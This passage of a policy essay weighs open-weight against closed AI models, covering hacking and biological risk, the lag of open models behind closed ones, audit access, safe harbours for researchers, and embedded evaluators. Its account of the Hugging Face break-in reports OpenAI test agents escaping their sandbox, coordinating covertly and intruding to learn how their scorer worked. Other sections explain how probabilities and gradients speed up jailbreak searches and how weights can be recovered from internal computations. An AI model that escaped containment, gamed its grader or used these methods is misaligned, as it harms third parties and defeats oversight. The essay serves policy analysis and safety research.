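Judging releases by marginal risk has a more basic weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, and developers regard any increase under 5 points as negligible. After ten releases, open models have gained 30 points, although no single release counted as risky. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too. Shevlane and Dafoe had answered a similar excuse, that someone else will soon publish the same thing, by telling researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

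### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems. They left a record of more than 17,000 actions.

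Hugging Face first tried to have closed AI models read through the record, using their developers' services. The record was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the record stayed on the company's computers.

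Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them.

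The episode is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse legitimate work. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, met that need immediately and without anybody's permission. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but it was still good enough to investigate an attack by some of them.

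The episode also shows that a developer can lose control of its own model even when it keeps the weights private. But OpenAI had turned off most of the model's safeguards, so this wasn't a case of outsiders defeating them. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could have turned the safeguards off too. Even Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

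A developer could instead verify investigators' identities and give them a version with fewer refusals. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered investigators a verified route, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. That seems a little too strong, because OpenAI had a trusted access programme for security work and added Hugging Face to it afterwards. Still, a company that discovers a break-in can't wait for a provider to approve its application. Kelley and Hugging Face advise keeping a tested model ready on one's own machines, which for most organisations means an open-weight model.

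Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes more broadly that the systems which stopped this attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, while a hospital may lack both and depend on old equipment that nobody can update without interrupting treatment.

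Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions don't show that any attacks succeeded, but the users plausibly fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, able to use such a model but not to build one.

### How long defenders have

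Defenders have more time to prepare when open models lag further behind the best closed ones. To measure the lag, researchers find the closed model that an open model has just matched and count the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. That estimate covers general ability, so it is weak evidence about any particular danger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, looked only at hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tests of particular skills as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In many-step simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months,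 compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Its simulated networks also had nobody defending them, which makes the results a poor guide to how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company.

These figures describe how long open models took to catch up in the past. AISI warns against assuming that open models will match the latest closed ones as quickly, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Both appeared in April 2026, so an open model would have matched them between August and November if the lag had held.

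Evidence since then suggests that the lag hasn't vanished. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader index of hacking ability. The broader index is probably the better guide, because a developer can pick a test on which its model looks close to the best.

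Defenders benefit from the lag only if they can find a flaw, repair it and install the repair before attackers get a comparable model. AI speeds up the first two steps much more than the third. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Working back from a fix to the flaw used to take an expert. Firefox's open code and the model's open weights both help the attacker here, although a closed model with weak safeguards might well do the same job.

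The obvious remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) imagine organisations using AI to write their own patches instead of waiting for the software's maker. That might be quicker, but a customer's own patch could break something, and it's unclear who would be liable. They call their predictions speculation, and it seems right to treat any confident claim about whether attackers or defenders will win the same way.

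### Giving the model to defenders first

A developer can use the lag by giving its most capable model only to defenders. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says the company restricted the model because it was so good at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's partners used it to look for flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme likewise gives approved organisations access to hacking abilities that it withholds from the public.

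Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but few large organisations could install many fixes in that time. Once the weights are public, Z.ai also can't cut off a partner that turns out to be untrustworthy, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still can.

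Restricted release gives defenders an advantage, at least in theory, and it fits Swire's advice to tell only defenders when a disclosure would greatly help both sides. Its main weakness is that a company has to choose the defenders. The company will think of big software makers and banks before a small charity or a volunteer who maintains a compression tool, yet the XZ backdoor showed how much can depend on such a volunteer. The chosen defenders can fix widely used software for everyone, but each user still has to install the fix.

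It is hard to tell how much these programmes have achieved. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a fairly weak secondhand source, reported in May that Mythos had found more than 10,000 critical flaws and that fewer than 1 per cent had been patched. If those figures are even roughly right, finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work. A programmer who blogs as jyn makes the same point and thinks capable open models mean Glasswing and Daybreak are running out of time.

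### Why biology may be different

Defenders have no equivalent of a quick software patch against a biological attack. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. Defence would take several years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, to show how much work even a fast response takes. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a defence might exist but would be very slow to deploy, and for some viruses there might be none. They mention HIV, which still has no vaccine.

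A common reply is that knowledge isn't what stops most would-be attackers, who also need materials, a suitable laboratory and the practical skill to make delicate procedures succeed. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information. They suggest that intervening at later stages of an attack may be more effective. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer, whatever model the customer has used.

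The reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. AISI found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions that year, and have since exceeded them by up to 60 per cent. Models are also increasingly able to help people during laboratory work, for example by suggesting why an experiment failed. This help partly substitutes for practical skill, but it doesn't supply materials or manual dexterity. Good answers to test questions also don't prove that a novice could follow them in the laboratory.

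Amodei and his critics are partly answering different questions. He mostly describes how bad a successful attack would be, while they describe how unlikely an attack is to succeed. Someone could accept both claims and still conclude that a small chance of a pandemic is worse than a large number of break-ins.

### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes these dangers seriously but opposes trying to restrict open weights now. He doubts open weights will be sustainable in the long run. But he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and react strongly, even excessively, after the first small one, so he expects that campaigning for early restrictions would use up a great deal of political goodwill and probably fail. He would save that effort for dangers that give no warning, above all a superintelligent AI that conceals its intentions until it is ready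 to take over.

He expects plenty of warning before hacking becomes catastrophic. Criminals would use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks frighten him more, but he notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would presumably make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to prompt a ban. Until then, the public would keep the benefits of open models. He values these models because people can use them without needing a few companies' permission.

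The weak point, as Alexander himself acknowledges, is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. There may be no attempt at all between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. If attempts occur at random, at an average rate of $r$ a year, and the mild stage lasts $T$ years, the chance that it passes without a warning is

$$P = e^{-rT}$$

With one attempt every two years and a mild stage of six months, the chance of no warning is $P = e^{-0.25}$, or about 78 per cent. Alexander answers that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it made them ten times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the true numbers, and an attempt would serve as a warning only if somebody noticed that the attacker had used AI. Alexander adds that hacking alone would probably be enough to alarm governments, though a government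 alarmed by hacking might not pay much attention to biology.

A ban after the first attack also wouldn't recall models already in circulation, so Alexander's plan works only if those models are not yet capable of the worst attacks. AISI saw a sudden jump in hacking ability in April 2026, which is a reason to doubt that dangerous abilities will always arrive gradually. Waiting is a reasonable risk with hacking, where early damage would probably be visible and mostly repairable, but it is much riskier with pandemics.

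## What do outside researchers need in order to find flaws and get them fixed?

Anyone with an account can find flaws in a closed model by using it. To find out what causes a flaw, or whether a model has abilities it doesn't normally show, researchers usually need its internals. They can download those for an open-weight model, but for a closed one they need the developer's permission. They also need the developer of a closed model to act on what they find, because no one else can.

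### From prompts to training data

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the main case for letting outsiders see more than a model's answers. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading closed models had relied mostly on prompting. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it makes possible |
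|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Answers to prompts | Test questions, handwritten attacks, automated trial and error |
| **Grey-box** | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| **De facto white-box** | Freedom to run any analysis on the model, but on the developer's machines | Attacks using gradients, study of internal computations, fine-tuning |
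| **White-box** | The weights | All of the above, plus copying the model |
| **Outside-the-box** | Training data, code, documents, results of internal tests | Tracing a flaw to its source, and testing what the developer didn't |

Even a little internal information can save a lot of work. Suppose a new wording of a forbidden request lowers the chance of a refusal from 99 to 95 per cent. A researcher who sees only the model's answers would have to try each wording nearly 300 times to have a good chance of noticing the drop. Someone who sees the model's probabilities could notice it at once and keep changing the wording in ways that make a refusal less likely.

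Gradients speed up the search further, because they show which changes to the text would weaken the refusal most. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that people writing by hand would almost never come up with. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. Open weights therefore help outsiders test closed models too, and help criminals attack them in the same way.

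Prompting can prove that a model has a flaw but can't prove that it has none, because nobody can try every prompt. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. With white-box access, she can also record the model's internal computations and train a small program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't registering the user's politics and so can't be pandering to them.

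That would be strong evidence, but a capable model almost certainly registers something the user has just told it, so the test would rarely clear a model. A correct guess also wouldn't show that the information affects the model's answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem.

An auditor who can fine-tune a closed model can remove its refusals and learn roughly what a thief could get it to do. Records of how the developer built the model can be just as informative. For example, if they show that the developer trained it on ratings from an unrepresentative group, an auditor can look for the biases that group was likely to have.

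*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, avoid some of the risks of deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage matters because customers use a model together with its filters, so they may be unable to reach a flaw that appears only with the filters off. However, a black-box tester often can't tell whether a filter or the model itself blocked a request. If a filter blocked it, the request would succeed for anyone who stole the weights and ran the model without the filter.

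Casper and colleagues compare techniques rather than the results of real audits, so they can't say how many more serious flaws a white-box audit would find in the same model. They also accept that handwritten prompts are among the most effective attacks on language models. Their argument is stronger for finding hidden abilities and the causes of flaws than for finding another jailbreak.

### Which studies needed open weights?

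*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers have done with each kind of access. The study, written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models. It found 258 whose research required the weights, and compared these with 137 papers that used closed models.

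Researchers fine-tuned a model in two thirds of the open-weight papers. They examined a model's internals in about a quarter, and in about as many they compressed a model to run on cheaper hardware. Rarer uses included merging models and training them further on large amounts of new text. Miller and colleagues identified eight kinds of use, five of which were possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning and examining internals were possible on closed models, but only in a very limited way. For instance, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and reported only three measures of training progress.

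All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that involved fine-tuning a closed model.

Some open-weight research was directly about safety. A team in Singapore examined Llama 2 and Mistral models layer by layer, identified several layers critical to safety, and edited them to make the models resist jailbreaks better. Another team made images that could control a model's output more than 80 per cent of the time. But researchers with only limited access, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, also found that either a handful of harmful examples or about 50,000 harmless ones could weaken GPT-3.5's refusals.

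The study by Miller and colleagues shows that researchers can't do whole categories of experiment through closed developers' services. Its two totals don't show which kind of model supports more research, because the researchers selected open-weight papers that needed access to the weights and looked at fewer closed-model papers. Much of the work also had nothing to do with safety.

Open weights have limits for researchers too. None of the eight families came with its original training data, so researchers needed a fully open model such as OLMo to trace a model's behaviour to that data. Most of the models were also fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers can develop a method on a small model, but they can't assume that their findings hold for the most capable closed ones.

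### When the model disappears

Suppose researchers report that a closed model gave dangerous medical advice in 8 of 100 conversations, and a year later another team finds 2 in 100. The developer may have improved the model, added a filter or changed the system prompt. The first team may have made a mistake or happened to get an unusually bad sample. If the developer has withdrawn the version the first team tested, nobody can repeat the experiment to find out.

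Even during a study, researchers may not know exactly what they are testing. Miller and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's mathematical ability in which researchers had to use the public website. They couldn't find out exactly which version they were using, and they could neither see nor change the setting that controls how random the answers are.

With an open-weight model, anyone who keeps the file can rerun a test on the same version. The developer of a closed model could offer something close to this by keeping old versions available to researchers under fixed names. Doing so would cost money but wouldn't require publishing any weights.

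### Permission to look

To learn whether a model will explain how to build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and asking usually breaks the developer's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated its "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions came without refunds and could soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

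Researchers also worry about lawsuits. American laws let companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or who get around technical protections on copyrighted work, and it isn't clear how these laws apply to jailbreaks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues say these risks push researchers towards milder problems and lead some to share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They note that this leaves out anyone who was too worried to do the research at all, so they may have underestimated the effect. Park and Park's model predicts the same pattern, in which obstacles deter well-meaning researchers more than criminals.

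Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow the companies' disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to penalise those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid harming users or taking their data. The company couldn't be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith, whereas Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time left that decision to the company alone.

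The technical promise is harder to keep, because a biologist testing a model's safeguards may send the same questions as someone planning an attack. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies that didn't want to let others decide which researchers to trust could instead offer an open appeals process and restore the accounts of people found to be doing honest research. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope of that protection remained unclear.

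A safe harbour makes black-box research safer for researchers but doesn't give them deeper access. It places very little burden on the developer, and it's hard to see a good reason for refusing the legal part.

### Two flaws, from discovery to repair

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws so that developers can reproduce each problem quickly. It says developers should accept reports of safety flaws as well as ordinary security bugs, and protect the people who send them. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Software has had parts of such a system for decades, and one is needed at least as much for AI, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

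In 2023, outside researchers Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a flaw in ChatGPT. When asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it would eventually stop and start producing text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they confirmed that the passages were memorised by finding them in a huge collection of internet text.

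The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings 90 days later. ChatGPT then began refusing requests to repeat a word forever. OpenAI could make this change for every user at once, but the change blocked only one way of extracting memorised text. The researchers warned that the model had still memorised the text and that another prompt might extract it. They also extracted memorised text from open-weight models, where nobody could apply even this partial fix to every copy.

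Openness helped outsiders find a worse flaw in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. Its developers had trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included more than a thousand links to confirmed child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues cite his work as an example of what access to training data allows.

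LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Around the same time, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had helped develop, from Hugging Face. The cleaned list gave future developers safer data, but it didn't change models that people had already trained, and copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in circulation. Outsiders had found the problem by examining public data, which they couldn't have done with ChatGPT, but the repair reached far fewer users.

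### Studying a model without taking it home

Casper and colleagues think outsiders could have most of the benefits of white-box access while the weights stay with the developer. A developer could let them run their own analyses on its servers. It could also give them a mock version of the model for designing tests, then run those tests on the real one. Or the outsiders could work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

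Remote access needs care, because the results of internal computations can give the weights away. In a typical step, a model multiplies a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, by a table of weights, $W$, to produce a new list:

$$y = Wx$$

A researcher who can see both $x$ and $y$ exactly for $n$ sufficiently different inputs can arrange them in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, and calculate the weights:

$$W = YX^{-1}$$

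If $n$ is 10,000, then 10,000 observations are enough to recover that part of the model. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, but could also use it as an excuse to refuse others. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

Outside researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by working on site, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave some of them a chance to try it. In July and August 2026, two people from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and what they could see.

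OpenAI first reported that its agents were looking for the answers to their hacking test, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them shared information on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

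The outsiders' understanding depended heavily on how much data they received. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. It turned out to be an agent's name, usually for one that was directing hundreds of others.

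They could also question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth. But they couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

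The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the questions that matter most for fixing the flaw: how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings and help improve its defences, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Paid advisers can be very good at this work, but they report to the client, and the public has to rely on the client's account of the result.

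OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR stood by its conclusions but, to its credit, admitted that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions it had considered how to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Any evaluator that needs a company's invitation for its next investigation has the same reason to avoid offending that company.

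Invited evaluators sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the conclusion wasn't adequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

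### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

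Anthropic's eventual agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, came much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

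Outside evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio started at this level when it reviewed the section on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should have this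 kind of commercial relationship with a company they assess.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. As described, this covers most of the access that Casper and colleagues asked for.

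Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's outside assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

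In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but says it doesn't provide the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

Employees may also be reluctant to tell outside evaluators about problems. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dispute may well make other employees hesitate.

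### What depends on the company's consent

Public weights wouldn't have helped much with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. A company that published every finished model could still have dangerous prototypes. The transcripts and the researchers who understood them were also inside OpenAI, so to learn what had happened, outsiders had to go there or have OpenAI send them the evidence.

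In principle, invited researchers can do nearly everything that an audit of a particular closed model requires. Open weights let people study a model without an invitation. A graduate student with an odd idea can try it without persuading a company that it's worthwhile, and other people can check the result years later. Studying open models is very useful for developing methods, but it can't verify a company's claims about a newer model that only its staff have seen.

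Outsiders can also test closed products without an invitation if they accept the risk of losing their accounts. For deeper access, companies still decide whom to admit, what to show them and, to varying degrees, what they may publish. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to independent auditors, but it is voluntary. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

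Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. A company can't decline an audit that the law requires, but the audit's value depends on who chooses the auditors and what they can see. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where American law limits auditors' conflicts of interest and a public board sets common standards. They also want auditors to state in every AI audit what access they had. A clean result is much weaker evidence if the auditors could only send prompts than if they could fine-tune the model and read its training records.

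## Does a worldwide research community produce better safety methods than a few companies?

Nobody has shown that a worldwide research community produces better safety methods than a few companies. Some widely used methods came from AI companies and others from universities or small independent groups. Most of them improved because people elsewhere could read about them, which is a good reason to publish research but a much weaker reason to release model weights.

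### Better answers, or a fairer way of deciding

People who want a worldwide effort on AI safety often predict that many independent researchers will find better solutions than a few companies, and also object to a few companies making private decisions that affect everyone. The objection could be right even if the prediction is wrong, because a company could find the best available safeguard and still have no right to decide for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

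The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) argues that a worldwide research community will produce better safety methods than a few companies. *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) starts from the idea that making a model safe requires understanding what it knows, which outsiders can't fully learn from a closed model's answers. They can report jailbreaks, but the developer doesn't document what it does with the reports. The resulting fixes tend to be "like band-aids", each covering one narrow behaviour. Ai2 thinks the problem is too big for any single institution, so it makes its OLMo models fully open.

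One argument for a worldwide community is that what counts as a safe answer depends on culture and context, yet most research on toxic output is in English. Ai2 released 425,000 test prompts in 17 languages and says they cover only a small part of the problem. A company in San Francisco could hire speakers of all 17, but people who live in a place are more likely to know which threats and insults matter there.

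Ai2 has also released practical tools such as WildTeaming, which collects tricks people have used to get around models' safeguards and combines them into new attacks. Ai2 says it finds up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. Such tools show that an open non-profit can do useful safety work, but companies may have better ones in-house. Ai2 also goes too far in saying that researchers without access to a model's internals have "no hope" of doing the necessary work, because outsiders have made at least one major discovery through a closed developer's paid service.

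The objection to private decisions is mainly about power. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. What worries him is that a handful of companies will decide who may work on the most advanced models and which research they may do. His example is a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed it after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. (He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both belong to an industry alliance that promotes open models.)

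Chatham House, a British policy institute, complains that debates about AI risk often ignore concentrated power, which it considers a fundamental risk in itself. It wants governments to pursue decentralisation much as they pursue competition policy. Creating a new model is too expensive for most organisations, but adapting an existing one often costs far less, so released weights let smaller organisations take part.

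Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, worry more about expertise. Almost everyone who understands the most capable systems works for the companies that build them, so a government that wants independent advice has few people to ask. They compare this with nuclear weapons, though they caution that the analogy is limited. Governments kept the details of bombs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy.

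That example supports a middle course. Asawa and Gonzalez propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would do advanced research, train experts and share knowledge without necessarily releasing weights. Konwinski wants a similar "research commons", though he concedes it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

The argument from concentrated power is serious, but it doesn't automatically favour open weights. Someone who publishes the weights of a dangerous model also makes a private decision for everyone, and no court or parliament can reverse it afterwards. A law that lets independent experts inspect closed models, or lets a regulator block a release, might spread power over safety decisions more than publishing the weights would.

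### Where five methods and findings came from

Researchers published all five of the following openly, but they had very different kinds of access to models:

| Method or finding | Who published it | Access they used | Who built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning from human feedback** (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | Their own systems | Nearly every maker of AI assistants |
| **Direct preference optimisation** (2023) | Stanford University | Open-weight models, published data | Meta, Ai2 and many others |
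| **Sparse autoencoders for language models** (2023) | An outside group, then Anthropic | Fully open models; Anthropic's own model | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, academics |
| **The refusal direction** (2024) | Mostly independent researchers | Open-weight models | Both attackers and defenders |
| **Emergent misalignment** (2025) | Small organisations and universities | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, open-weight models | OpenAI, Anthropic, academics |

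Learning from human feedback did much to turn language models into usable assistants. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The researchers trained a separate program, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trained the robot to earn high scores from it. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

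The reward model uses a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, had published in 1952. If the reward model gives options $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so an option that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. Academics had also trained software agents on human judgements before 2017. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It kept the weights closed but described the method in detail. The same year, Anthropic published a large collection of human preferences from its own work.

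Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford simplified the method in 2023. Developers had been looking for a model $\pi$ that earned high rewards without straying too far from the starting model, $\pi_{ref}$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the ideal model is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

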